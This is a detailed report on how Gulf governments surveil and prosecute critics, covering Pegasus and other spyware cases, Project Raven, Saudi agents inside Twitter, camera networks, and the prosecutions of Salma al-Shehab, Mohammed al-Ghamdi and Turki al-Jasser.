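Ahmed Mansoor is an Emirati engineer and poet. He became an activist in 2006 and soon helped free two Emiratis whom the state had jailed for online comments, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Persecution of Ahmed Mansoor*. In 2009 he led a petition against a restrictive media law, and the president suspended the law. In March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, he and four others launched a petition for democratic reforms.

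That same month, someone emailed Mansoor FinFisher, the first spyware known to have been sent to him. It was disguised as a copy of the petition, but he noticed that the file was a program and did not open it. The authorities arrested all five men in April. In November a court sentenced Mansoor to three years for publicly insulting the country's leaders, and the president freed the group after an international outcry. But the government kept Mansoor's passport, and $140,000 disappeared from his bank account. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that attackers also beat him twice in one week.

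In July 2012, Hacking Team's spyware infected Mansoor's laptop through a Word document and sent data to an Emirati intelligence agency. According to *The Million Dollar Dissident*, the agency apparently answered to the office of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the current president. Intruders got into Mansoor's email account soon afterwards. Several more attempts in 2013 and 2014, mostly using cheap, widely available tools, failed.

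On 10 and 11 August 2016, Mansoor received text messages promising "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons. The Tyee's *Chasing Shadows Excerpt* (2025) recounts that he was by then wary of anything unexpected and forwarded the first message to Marczak instead of opening the link. The researchers opened the link on their own phone and watched unknown software install itself. The attack combined three flaws unknown to Apple, which released an update fixing them about ten days after hearing from the researchers.

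Marczak and Scott-Railton named the UAE government as the likely operator because the attack was expensive, NSO sold only to governments, and the UAE had targeted Mansoor before. This evidence was circumstantial, but invoices made public in 2018 showed that the UAE had been paying NSO for years.

Shortly before midnight on 19 March 2017, ten police officers raided Mansoor's home and took him away, along with the family's phones and laptops, including the children's. His family did not know where he was for more than a year. In 2018 a closed court convicted him on five charges, all based on his human rights work. The prosecution relied on tweets, talks he gave over Skype, and his emails and WhatsApp messages to groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Some of the emails went back to 2011, and he no longer had them in his account. Spyware could have supplied them, but the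 police also had his devices, and the authorities have refused to publish the charge sheet or the judgment.

The court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him one million dirhams, about $275,000. It also ordered three years of surveillance after his release, as The Express Tribune's *UAE sentences prominent activist to decade in jail* (2018) reported. The Federal Supreme Court upheld the sentence on 31 December 2018.

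Mansoor has spent his imprisonment in isolation, for years without a mattress. In 2019 he went on hunger strike for 49 days and lost 11 kilograms. The authorities then let him phone his wife and mother twice a month and go into the sunlight three times a week. In July 2021 a London-based news site published a letter in which he described his treatment. Human Rights Watch (2022) says state security retaliated. According to PEN America's *Ahmed Mansoor*, reports had emerged by early 2022 that the authorities were withholding his medication and had taken his reading glasses.

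In July 2024 a court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor to 15 more years in prison in a mass trial, for allegedly supporting an organisation called the Justice and Dignity Committee, according to PEN International's *Ahmed MANSOOR*. The Federal Supreme Court rejected his last appeal in March 2025. In November 2026 he was still in Al-Sadr prison in Abu Dhabi, reportedly in a cell with no bed, drinking water or shower, according to PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*. His sentences total 25 years and would keep him in prison until 2042, when he will be in his seventies.

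### Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist, has lived in England since 2003. His YouTube videos about the royal family and human rights in Saudi Arabia have drawn more than 345 million views. In September 2017 a brother-in-law of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman phoned him and warned, "we will get you here in our ways, you dog".

Between 20 and 24 June 2018, Al-Masarir received three text messages disguised as a newspaper offer, a parcel notice and a news alert, and he opened the links. When Marczak examined his two iPhones, neither could install updates, which is a known effect of Pegasus. The links led to the same installation server as links sent to other Saudi critics. Marczak also found that at least one device on British Telecom's network had repeatedly contacted KINGDOM's servers that summer, while Al-Masarir was using a British Telecom connection.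 This is weak evidence by itself because the company has millions of customers, but it is consistent with the other findings.

On 31 August 2018, two men, one wearing an earpiece, followed Al-Masarir from a café in London. They accused him of talking about the Saudi royal family and called him a "slave of Qatar", a country that Saudi Arabia was then blockading. One of them punched him in the face. A stranger who said he was a Saudi businessman then warned Al-Masarir's friend not to get involved and claimed, "we run the police".

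Al-Masarir sued in November 2019. Saudi Arabia argued that nothing showed it was liable for the hacking or the assault, and that in any case it had immunity, according to LBC. Under Britain's State Immunity Act of 1978, people generally cannot sue a foreign state in British courts, except for personal injury that the state causes by an act in the United Kingdom. On 19 August 2022, Mr Justice Julian Knowles allowed the case to proceed. To do so, he had to decide whether Saudi Arabia was responsible for the spyware and the assault, and he found it more likely than not that it was responsible for both.

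Saudi lawyers contested the evidence at that stage, although their only witness statements came from their own solicitor. They then appealed on the law of immunity but did not challenge the findings of fact. The Court of Appeal ordered Saudi Arabia to deposit £210,000 as security for costs. Saudi Arabia did not pay, and the court ended the appeal, as Leigh Day's *Court of Appeal strikes out Saudi Government case in Pegasus spyware claim* (2024) reported. Saudi Arabia has taken no part in the case since December 2023.

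Saini gave judgment against Saudi Arabia on 26 January 2026 without a full trial. The test was whether it had any real prospect of defending the claim. He held that a party that refuses to take part cannot complain if the court draws serious conclusions about it, but that the court still needs a sound factual basis. He found a "compelling basis" for holding Saudi Arabia or its agents responsible for the hacking. He reached the same conclusion about the assault on weaker evidence, which consists of the motive, the earpiece and the men's words. No court has established who the attackers were.

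The judge awarded Al-Masarir £3,025,662.83. More than £2.5 million was for lost future earnings, because he had developed severe depression and stopped making videos. The total also included £100,000 for psychiatric injury and £500 for the punches. A psychiatrist had testified that learning about the spyware would have caused a relapse even without the assault, because it made the threats against him seem much more real. Spyware can thus silence someone who lives beyond the reach of the Saudi police and has never depended on Saudi welfare.

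Saudi Arabia is not publicly known to have paid the damages. *Saudi satirist hacked with Pegasus spyware wins damages in court battle*, published on the day of the ruling, could not establish whether the country would pay or appeal. Saudi Arabia had already ignored orders to pay £150,000 and £180,000 of Al-Masarir's costs, and Saini expected that the ruling would have to be enforced abroad.

A court case in Britain may also change the law. Two Bahraini dissidents there are suing Bahrain for allegedly infecting their laptops with FinFisher, and an appeal court denied Bahrain immunity. The UK Supreme Court was reviewing that decision in February 2026, according to Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026).

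### What the companies say, and who owns them now

NSO says in its defence that it sells only to governments and that they alone operate Pegasus. Starks (2026) recalls in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that a spokesman insisted in 2024 that neither the company nor its employees could see what the system gathered. NSO does not discuss particular customers. When an Israeli interviewer asked its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, in January 2019 whether it had sold Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, he said, "We will neither confirm nor deny."

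In the same interview, Hulio said he had checked all of NSO's clients and that none had used its technology on the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He could not have known this without a way to find out whom they were watching. NSO has said it can demand a customer's records when it suspects misuse. That would make the two statements consistent, but it would also mean that NSO can investigate its customers when it chooses to.

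Others dispute that customers work alone. WhatsApp argued in court in 2024 that NSO operated the spyware itself. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery network and monitoring customers' systems. On 2 December 2026, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had "full access" to what Poland's previous government collected with Pegasus. NSO did not respond to requests for comment. If the critics are right, the company shares responsibility for what Gulf customers did with its product.

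In 2025, US judge Phyllis Hamilton barred NSO from attacking WhatsApp's users and ordered it to pay $4.4 million in a case about the targeting of 1,400 people in 2019. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, later went back to court over new attempts that it linked to NSO (*Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 October 2026, Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had withheld too much detail to prove its case (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026).

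NSO is now passing from Israeli to American owners. Calcalist reported that a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed in October 2025 to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars. Ten years earlier, its owner had explored selling it for up to $1 billion. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that the new chairman is David Friedman, Donald Trump's first ambassador to Israel.

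The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and the company was still on it in June 2026. Tech Policy Press points out that the list covers only foreign companies, so an American corporate structure might let NSO avoid it. Israel's defence ministry will continue to supervise the company, according to an NSO spokesperson in heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*.

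The German company behind FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, and Hacking Team has operated as Memento Labs since 2019. *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026) reported that the United States had lifted sanctions on some Intellexa executives around the start of 2026. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found that Pegasus was still in use in 2026, when someone hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade with it. The UAE used spyware from three suppliers in its attempts to hack Mansoor, so the failure of any one company is unlikely to leave a Gulf government without spyware for long.

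### The targets and the cost

Gulf operators have targeted citizens at home and in exile. Nine Bahraini activists had Pegasus on their iPhones between June 2020 and February 2021, according to Citizen Lab's *NSO Group*. KINGDOM's targets abroad included the satirist Omar Abdulaziz in Canada, an Amnesty researcher, and the American journalist Ben Hubbard, who was writing a book about the Saudi crown prince. Researchers have also found spyware on the phones of people close to Khashoggi.

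Some targets belonged to ruling families. An English family court found that the ruler of Dubai, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had authorised the use of Pegasus against the mother of two of his children. The emails that the New York Times described in 2018 included Emirati requests to intercept the calls of the emir of Qatar and of a powerful Saudi prince. Welfare programmes could not make such people less of a threat, because they are already rich.

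The known targets are a skewed sample because activists and journalists are most likely to take their phones to researchers, whereas a drug smuggler or a member of Islamic State would not. The cases therefore prove that Gulf governments used spyware against peaceful critics, but they cannot show how much of the governments' spyware use was against such people.

Spyware costs so little compared with welfare that no Gulf government would have to cut benefits to buy it. If Haaretz's figure of $55 million is right, Saudi Arabia paid about as much for Pegasus as the Citizen Account programme now pays out in two days. The UAE's Hacking Team licence cost less per device than the average Saudi family receives from that programme in two months. These prices exclude the staff who choose the targets and read the messages, and the police and prisons that may follow.

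The Saudi government bought Pegasus spyware in the summer of 2017, around the time Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, and that December it made the first cash payment to citizens under its Citizen Account program. A new crown prince securing his position had reason to do both, so the timing does not show whether he would have spied on more people if he had paid them less.

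## State hacking units, agents inside companies and domestic monitoring

A government that buys Pegasus needs permission from the seller and the seller's government to use it. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's exports, and NSO reportedly ended a contract in the UAE after learning that the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus against his former wife. A state that employs its own hackers can choose targets without a vendor's approval, and no outside company can inspect its records. When Apple fixes a flaw the hackers were using, they can look for another themselves instead of waiting for a supplier to find one.

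A state hacking unit needs skilled staff as well as software. Van Grack and Folio (2021), in *Prosecuting Project Raven*, point out that someone who buys an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, may not know how to use it. The unit also needs people who can research a target, disguise where an attack comes from and interpret the stolen data. The UAE hired Americans who had learned this work in the US military and intelligence agencies.

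### Project Raven

In 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor, to help it set up an agency like the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. One of CyberPoint's contracts was codenamed Raven. Reuters described the project in January 2019, after interviewing nine former team members. CyberPoint had recruited more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. It first told new employees they would help defend the UAE against hackers and terrorists, but in a second briefing they learned that their real job was to break into other people's devices and accounts.

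Lori Stroud, a former NSA analyst who agreed to be named, and her colleagues told Reuters that the Americans chose the methods and prepared the attacks, but an Emirati usually launched them so that the Americans could deny having hacked anyone. The unit first targeted members of Islamic State and later added foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. One of the activists was Ahmed Mansoor, whom the UAE also attacked with commercial spyware. Stroud left after she found that the unit was spying on Americans.

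CyberPoint needed a licence from the US State Department for this work, and accounts of what the licence allowed differ. One alleged victim says in a later lawsuit that it covered only defensive services. Reuters reported that it let CyberPoint collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE, as long as the company did not target Americans. A statement of facts that three Raven managers accepted (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021) fits Reuters' version better, because it refers to hacking services that the team could lawfully provide while it kept to the licence. The Emirati government also signed the terms, promising Washington not to target people in the United States.

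Between December 2015 and February 2016, the UAE moved the project from CyberPoint to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Van Grack and Folio suggest that the timing was connected to concerns some of the Americans had already raised about the collection of their compatriots' data. According to the statement of facts, DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise of its own, so it hired Raven's managers at higher pay. They kept working in the same building and at the same terminals, and then recruited former colleagues by telling them about the better pay and larger hacking budget.

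CyberPoint's lawyers had warned the managers, in writing and in person, that Americans could not legally do this work for DarkMatter without a new licence. Neither the managers nor DarkMatter applied for one. The UAE thus kept the American staff without the American supervision that had come with them. Over the next four years the unit collected data from "thousands of targets around the world". The statement does not show how many of them were militants, foreign officials or peaceful critics.

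Three of the managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, avoided trial by signing the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* in September 2021. They admitted the facts and agreed to cooperate with the FBI. Baier had to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, sums that prosecutors based on their earnings at DarkMatter. None of them may ever hold an American security clearance again or work for the UAE's security services. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms.

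Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, consider this extraordinarily lenient. They think a conviction would have been hard to win. If CyberPoint's staff had already targeted an activist while working under an American licence, the defendants could have argued that they believed the same work was legal at DarkMatter.

### Karma

DarkMatter's best-known tool was Karma, a zero-click attack that the unit began using in 2016 to hack iPhones. Reuters reported that the operators obtained photographs, emails, text messages and locations from the phones of hundreds of people, including the emir of Qatar, a senior Turkish official and the Yemeni activist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Tawakkol Karman.

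Even with its own staff, the UAE relied on foreign suppliers. DarkMatter bought essential parts of Karma from two American companies, and had to turn to the second after an Apple update made the first company's product less effective. Because the UAE had its own unit, it could combine parts from several sellers and choose its targets without any seller's approval.

One alleged target was Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi who campaigned for women's right to drive and against the rules that put women under male guardians. She is suing DarkMatter and the three managers in the United States. The judge in her case, Immergut (2025), in *Opinion and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, summarised what she alleges:

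- The unit gave her the codename "Purple Sword" and took data from her iPhone, including while she was in the United States for a conference in late 2017.
- On 13 March 2018, Emirati police arrested her and sent her to Saudi Arabia.
- In May 2018, the Saudi authorities moved her to a secret prison, where interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications.
- The charges against her referred to her contacts with human rights advocates and organisations abroad.

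No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. At this stage, Immergut had to assume they were and decided only whether the case could go ahead. She allowed the hacking claims and dismissed a separate claim that the three men had committed a crime against humanity. The defendants then asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, according to *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter* (2025), a court filing published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that represents AlHathloul. AlHathloul is out of prison, but EFF says a travel ban still prevents her from leaving Saudi Arabia.

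The interrogators' knowledge is the strongest part of her account, although they could have got it from someone she wrote to or from another hack. If she is right, Saudi Arabia benefited from a hacking unit it had not built or paid for. In that case, counting only each state's own tools would understate what its police can find out.

### Saudi agents inside Twitter

Karma and Pegasus are useful only when the operator knows whose phone to attack. In the early 2010s, many Saudis criticised the government on Twitter under false names, but Twitter held their email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Saudi officials got access to that information by recruiting two Twitter employees.

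Ahmad Abouammo, an American, joined Twitter in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. An appeal court's account of his case appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). In 2014 he met Bader Binasaker, a close aide of Mohammed bin Salman, who was then running the private office of his father, the crown prince. That December, in London, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch and talked to him about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker later emailed him a file on the account.

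Over the next few months, Abouammo repeatedly looked up the email address and phone number behind @mujtahidd. He also opened the private details of a second account, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. In February 2015, Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. In March, Abouammo wrote to Binasaker, "We will delete evil my brother." Two more payments of $100,000 followed after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

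Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, apparently obtained far more. Prosecutors accused him of accessing thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East Eye. He left the country the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and sent his resignation while travelling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019). He then got a job at the crown prince's charitable foundation. He has never stood trial, so the evidence against him is untested.

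FBI agents visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them that Binasaker had paid him for consulting and that the watch was plastic and worth about $500, although he had tried to sell it for $42,000. When the agents asked for proof of the consulting, he went upstairs and emailed them an invoice. Its metadata showed that he had created it while they waited downstairs.

In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to give up $242,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The prosecution never recovered his WhatsApp messages to Binasaker. The trial judge acknowledged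 that no direct evidence showed he had passed on the information he looked up, but found the circumstantial evidence substantial.

The appeal court upheld all the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing, and Abouammo left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction for the false invoice. He had written it in Seattle, so he should not have been tried for it in California (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). The ruling left his conviction as a Saudi agent in place, and the case went back to the appeal court.

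At the sentencing, a woman testified that the authorities in Saudi Arabia had arrested her brother, a Red Cross worker there, because of a Twitter account on which he posted satire about the government. She said they kept him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. The appeal court's summary of her testimony does not link his arrest to Abouammo's searches, but her account is evidence of what could happen to users whose identities were exposed, which is why the theft of a few phone numbers mattered so much.

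Unlike spyware, the Twitter operation addressed the ruler's difficulty in knowing who his opponents are. Access to Twitter's records let Saudi officials identify people who had declared their opposition believing they were anonymous. It did not reveal opponents who kept their views to themselves.

### Al-Qahtani's "electronic army"

Saudi officials also tried to control what other users saw on Twitter. Saud al-Qahtani, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, ran the royal court's media centre. He also ran what Dawn's *Twitter suspends accounts operated by Saudi adviser Qahtani, ‘state-run media’* calls an "electronic army", which defended the kingdom's image and attacked its supposed enemies. Saudi critics called the army's accounts "flies" because they swarmed around anyone who criticised the government. In August 2017, al-Qahtani asked his followers to suggest names for a blacklist of the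 state's opponents. He lost his post in October 2018 amid allegations that he was involved in Khashoggi's killing.

Twitter closed al-Qahtani's account in September 2019 for manipulating the platform, without giving details. That December it took down 88,000 accounts run by Smaat, a Saudi marketing company, and tied 5,929 of them to a state-backed operation. It removed another 5,350 accounts in April 2020, according to DFRLab's *Suspicious Twitter accounts promote Saudi Arabia, call for reinstating Saud Al-Qahtani* (2023). By 2023, suspicious accounts were calling for al-Qahtani's return to office.

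These takedowns do not show how many accounts al-Qahtani himself commanded. Smaat worked for commercial customers as well as government departments, and its accounts also posted about religion and the weather, probably to look like ordinary users. But the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* identifies one of Smaat's founders as Ahmed Almutairi, whom American prosecutors accuse of acting as the go-between for the two Twitter employees in the spying.

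Praise for the king from a fake account is propaganda, but a public blacklist is coercion because it threatens the people on it. It also gets ordinary supporters to do some police work, which costs the state almost nothing, although a list compiled this way will include people named only because somebody dislikes them.

### Cameras, messaging apps and AI policing

Officials in the Gulf openly promote much of their domestic monitoring equipment as a way to prevent crime and traffic accidents, and it does serve those purposes. In January 2010, assassins killed a Hamas commander, Mahmoud al-Mabhouh, in a Dubai hotel. Dubai's police reconstructed the suspects' movements from security cameras at the airport, hotels and a shopping centre, and published the footage. Newer systems can do part of that work automatically.

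| System | What officials say they installed | Use that officials describe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Eye, Abu Dhabi | Thousands of linked cameras, from 2016 | Traffic control and public safety |
| Oyoon ("eyes"), Dubai | Cameras with face recognition, from 2018 | The arrest of 319 suspects in the first year |
| World Cup stadiums, Qatar | About 15,000 cameras, some with face recognition, in 2022 | Crowd control and stadium security |
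| Pilgrimage sites, Mecca | Thousands of cameras, with AI to search the footage, in use in 2025 | Finding dangerous crowding |

None of these descriptions mentions political opponents. There is also no well-documented case of a Gulf government using automatic face recognition to find a peaceful critic. This is weak reassurance, because state security trials are often closed and prosecutors need not reveal how the police found someone. During Bahrain's 2011 uprising, government supporters circulated photographs of protesters with their faces circled and asked others to name them, and arrests followed. A face-recognition network could identify people in such photographs within minutes.

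ToTok, a messaging app from Abu Dhabi, raises a similar problem of evidence. Emirati regulators have long blocked voice calls on WhatsApp and Skype, and ToTok attracted millions of users in 2019 by offering free calls that were not blocked. That December the New York Times reported that, according to American officials, the Emirati government was using the app to follow its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper linked the company behind the app to DarkMatter. ToTok denied spying, but Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

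A security researcher, Patrick Wardle, examined the app for the newspaper and found no malicious code. Users gave ToTok access to their contacts and location, as they do with many apps. If the officials were right, the state could get this data from the company's servers without hacking anybody. His analysis could not show whether the security services were reading the data, and no critic is publicly known to have gone to prison because of ToTok. But such an app could record who talks to whom across a whole population, while Pegasus is too expensive and conspicuous to use on that scale.

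AI policing is better documented outside the Gulf. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces how six AI systems came into use in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The study includes only systems with enough public documentation in English, which favours countries with investigative journalists and open procurement. One feature it found to enable authoritarian practices, in democracies as well as autocracies, was centralising administrative records for use in law enforcement and political punishment.

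Gulf governments hold many such records. Saudis use Absher, an interior ministry app, to renew passports and pay fines. Until the law changed in 2019, a man could also use it to allow or forbid foreign travel by the women under his guardianship, and the system could alert him by text message when one of them used her passport. These controls were official features of the app. A welfare register could also make coercion easier by giving the police addresses, relatives and incomes, but there is no public evidence that they have used the Citizen Account's register to find critics.

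### Hiring expertise with oil money

DarkMatter acquired skills in a few months that the United States had spent decades developing. Reuters reported that Raven jobs could pay more than $200,000 a year. A hundred specialists at that salary would cost $20 million a year, a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars the government earns from oil. The UAE did not have to wait for its universities to train enough hackers or persuade its own engineers to spy on their neighbours.

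Foreign staff are also less of a threat to a ruler. A strong security service may turn against the ruler who pays it, but a team of American technicians is very unlikely to seize power in Abu Dhabi, because they have no local following and the government can end their right to live in the country. They can also leave, however, and the UAE could not stop former employees from talking to Reuters or the FBI. American prosecutors could punish the managers even after the UAE had moved the work to its own company. Hiring foreigners gave the UAE more freedom than buying from NSO, though less than a unit of trained Emiratis would have given it.

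The UAE expanded its hacking unit while cutting petrol subsidies, which is consistent with substituting surveillance for welfare but does not establish it. Oil fell from more than $110 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in January 2016, and the UAE stopped subsidising petrol in August 2015. A few months later, DarkMatter's managers were promising recruits a bigger hacking budget. But the UAE also wanted to free its hackers from American rules, which was reason enough to expand the unit. Hacking, like commercial spyware, also costs too little for the fall in oil income to have forced a choice between hackers and subsidies.

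## Prosecution of people who criticise online

Police can learn what a critic says in private by hacking the critic's phone. Prosecutors still need an offence to charge before a court can imprison the critic, and they have many to choose from under Gulf laws. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have published English versions of laws that their prosecutors use against online speech, so English readers can check what these laws prohibit.

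### Broad offences

Saudi Arabia's 2017 counter-terrorism law defines terrorism to include non-violent acts, as well as the conventional category of acts meant to kill or seriously injure people in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. The *Law on Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2017), as published in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), classes an act as a terrorist crime if the person intends to "disturb public order", "endanger national unity" or "undermine state reputation or status". A tweet about corruption could qualify if the judges accept that its author wanted to make the state look bad.

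Anyone who calls the king or the crown prince an infidel, or "challenges him in his religion or justice", faces five to ten years in prison. Expressing sympathy with a terrorist ideology carries three to eight years. People who know of an attempted terrorist crime and do not report it can get up to five years. Since a tweet can be a terrorist crime, the wife of a man who runs an anonymous account could in principle face prison for not reporting him. When the law came out, Human Rights Watch objected that it criminalised many peaceful acts unrelated to terrorism.

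Prosecutors can also use the older Anti-Cybercrime Law. Its Article 6 allows up to five years in prison and a fine of 3 million riyals ($800,000) for online content that disturbs public order, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth*, a joint statement by press-freedom and digital-rights groups.

The main Emirati law on online speech took effect in January 2022. Article 25 of the *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (UAE Legislation, 2021) punishes anyone who publishes material "with the intention of mocking or damaging the reputation, prestige, or dignity" of the state. It also protects the country's founding leaders, its currency and its national anthem. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 500,000 dirhams, about $136,000.

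Article 52, on rumours, covers false news and also reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". Because the article lists such reports separately from false ones, a person could apparently break it by publishing something true. The minimum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams ($27,000), and both double during an emergency. The law classes both mockery and rumours as crimes against state security. Yet a prosecutor may drop either charge in return for a payment, so the punishment for the same joke could range from a fine to five years in prison.

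The Emirati law also forbids online surveys without a permit, which is probably one reason there is so little independent evidence of what Emiratis think of their government.

### Special courts and travel bans

Saudi Arabia's counter-terrorism law changes the procedure as well as the offence. Once the authorities call a post terrorism, they can treat its author as follows:

1. The Presidency of State Security, which runs domestic intelligence, can forbid the suspect to leave the country and need not tell the suspect about the ban.
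2. Prosecutors can hold the suspect for up to twelve months before trial, and the special court can extend that.
3. They can bar outside contact for 90 days, or longer if the court agrees, and restrict access to a lawyer during the investigation.
4. The Specialized Criminal Court hears the case. It may question witnesses while the accused and the defence lawyer are out of the room, and withhold the witnesses' names.
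5. After prison, a Saudi citizen may not travel abroad for as long again as the sentence. The state deports a foreigner and does not let them return.

A travel ban requires almost no government resources. It keeps a former prisoner away from foreign journalists and parliaments, and within reach of the police if the criticism starts again. It also keeps them dependent on a country where the state is the largest employer. Citizens under a ban cannot go into exile as dissidents elsewhere might, while foreign critics lose the right to stay.

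### Salma al-Shehab

Salma al-Shehab, a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds and mother of two, tweeted in support of women's rights. She belongs to the Shia minority and had about 2,600 followers, according to L'Orient Today's *After four years of detention for critical tweets, Saudi activist released*. The police arrested her on 15 January 2021 while she was visiting Saudi Arabia. She spent 285 days in solitary confinement and had no lawyer before her trial, as Amnesty International's *Salma al-Shehab Released from Prison in Saudi Arabia* (2025) records.

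In March 2022 the Specialized Criminal Court sentenced her to six years in prison. The charges included aiding "those seeking to disturb public order" and spreading false information. She appealed, the prosecution asked for a longer sentence, and in August the appeal judges raised it to 34 years. The Middle East Democracy Center notes that she also received a 34-year travel ban, because the counter-terrorism law makes the ban as long as the prison term.

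The Supreme Court sent the case back in January 2023. The special court then dropped the cybercrime charges but kept others, and sentenced her to 27 years in prison and a 27-year travel ban. In September 2024, after foreign pressure, it cut the prison term to four years, with four more suspended. She left prison on 10 February 2025. L'Orient Today reported that the final sentence included a travel ban, but Amnesty said in April 2025 that it was still unclear what restrictions she faced.

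The courts thus gave al-Shehab sentences of 6, 34, 27 and 4 years for the same tweets. Because the law is so loose, Saudi users can hardly predict the punishment for a post, and this uncertainty may frighten people more than a fixed penalty would. The loose law also lets the government respond to foreign criticism without admitting that the prosecution was wrong.

### Mohammed al-Ghamdi

Saudi police arrested Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, in June 2022. His case began with five tweets from an anonymous account with fewer than ten followers, according to *Ignoring UN Experts’ Decision*, a statement by the Saudi human rights group SANAD. Amnesty International says his posts on X and YouTube criticised the king, the crown prince and Saudi foreign policy, and called for the release of imprisoned clerics. The Specialized Criminal Court sentenced him to death on 9 July 2023.

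That September, according to NDTV's *Saudi man jailed for 30 years for criticising government on social media*, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that the government was "ashamed" of the case and that he hoped the outcome could change. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in August 2024, then sentenced al-Ghamdi to 30 years in prison on the same charges the following month. He remained in prison after United Nations experts ruled in his favour.

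Al-Ghamdi's brother Saeed, an Islamic scholar and critic of the government, lives in Britain. He told Amnesty International that he believes the authorities were punishing him through his brother. This would explain why they prosecuted Al-Ghamdi over an account with almost no readers, but it is hard to prove because the special court's appeal chamber does not issue written judgments. Amnesty has also found 40 cases in which relatives of exiled activists discovered they were under travel bans but had received no official notice.

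Al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, had probably spent his career on a public salary, one of the main benefits the Saudi state gives its citizens. He still criticised the king, and he was prosecuted even though he was little known.

### Turki al-Jasser

Turki al-Jasser was a journalist who wrote for the newspaper *Al-Taqrir* about women's rights, corruption and the Palestinians. The police raided his home in March 2018 and took his computer and phones. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Saudi Arabia executes journalist Turki al-Jasser on treason, terrorism charges* (2025), the authorities believed that he ran an anonymous Twitter account about corruption in the royal family. How they linked him to the account is not publicly known.

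For almost two years nobody outside the prison system knew where he was. In February 2020 the government told a United Nations working group that he was in al-Ha'ir prison in Riyadh, and let him contact his family once. He then disappeared again. On 14 June 2025 the interior ministry announced that it had executed him for treason, financing terrorism and undermining "the security of society and the stability of the state", as quoted in ALQST's *Saudi journalist’s execution highlights use of death penalty to eliminate dissent* (2025).

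The country's highest court had upheld al-Jasser's death sentence, but it was unclear where his trial took place or how long it lasted, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Journalist executed after seven years behind bars* (2025). The ministry gave no evidence for the claim that he had conspired with people abroad and taken their money. Outsiders cannot rule out that he did more than write. But a government with proof of a foreign plot would have had good reason to publish some of it, and he had no lawyer to challenge whatever evidence the prosecutors had.

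The execution came four months after al-Shehab's release. ALQST, a Saudi human rights group based in London, took it as evidence that the releases of early 2025 were not a turning point.

### The Emirati mass trials

In March 2013 the UAE's Federal Supreme Court began trying 94 Emirati critics of the government together. Most of them were connected with al-Islah, an Islamist association similar in outlook to the Muslim Brotherhood. Prosecutors accused them of running a secret organisation that planned to seize power. The defendants, some of whom had signed the 2011 petition, said they wanted peaceful reform.

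On 2 July 2013 the court convicted 69 of the 94 defendants and acquitted the other 25. It sentenced 56 to ten years in prison, five to seven years, and eight who were abroad to fifteen years. Those convicted could not appeal. The authorities kept foreign reporters and independent observers out of the hearings. Abdulla al-Hadidi, the son of one defendant, attended as a relative and tweeted about what he saw, and another court sent him to prison for ten months.

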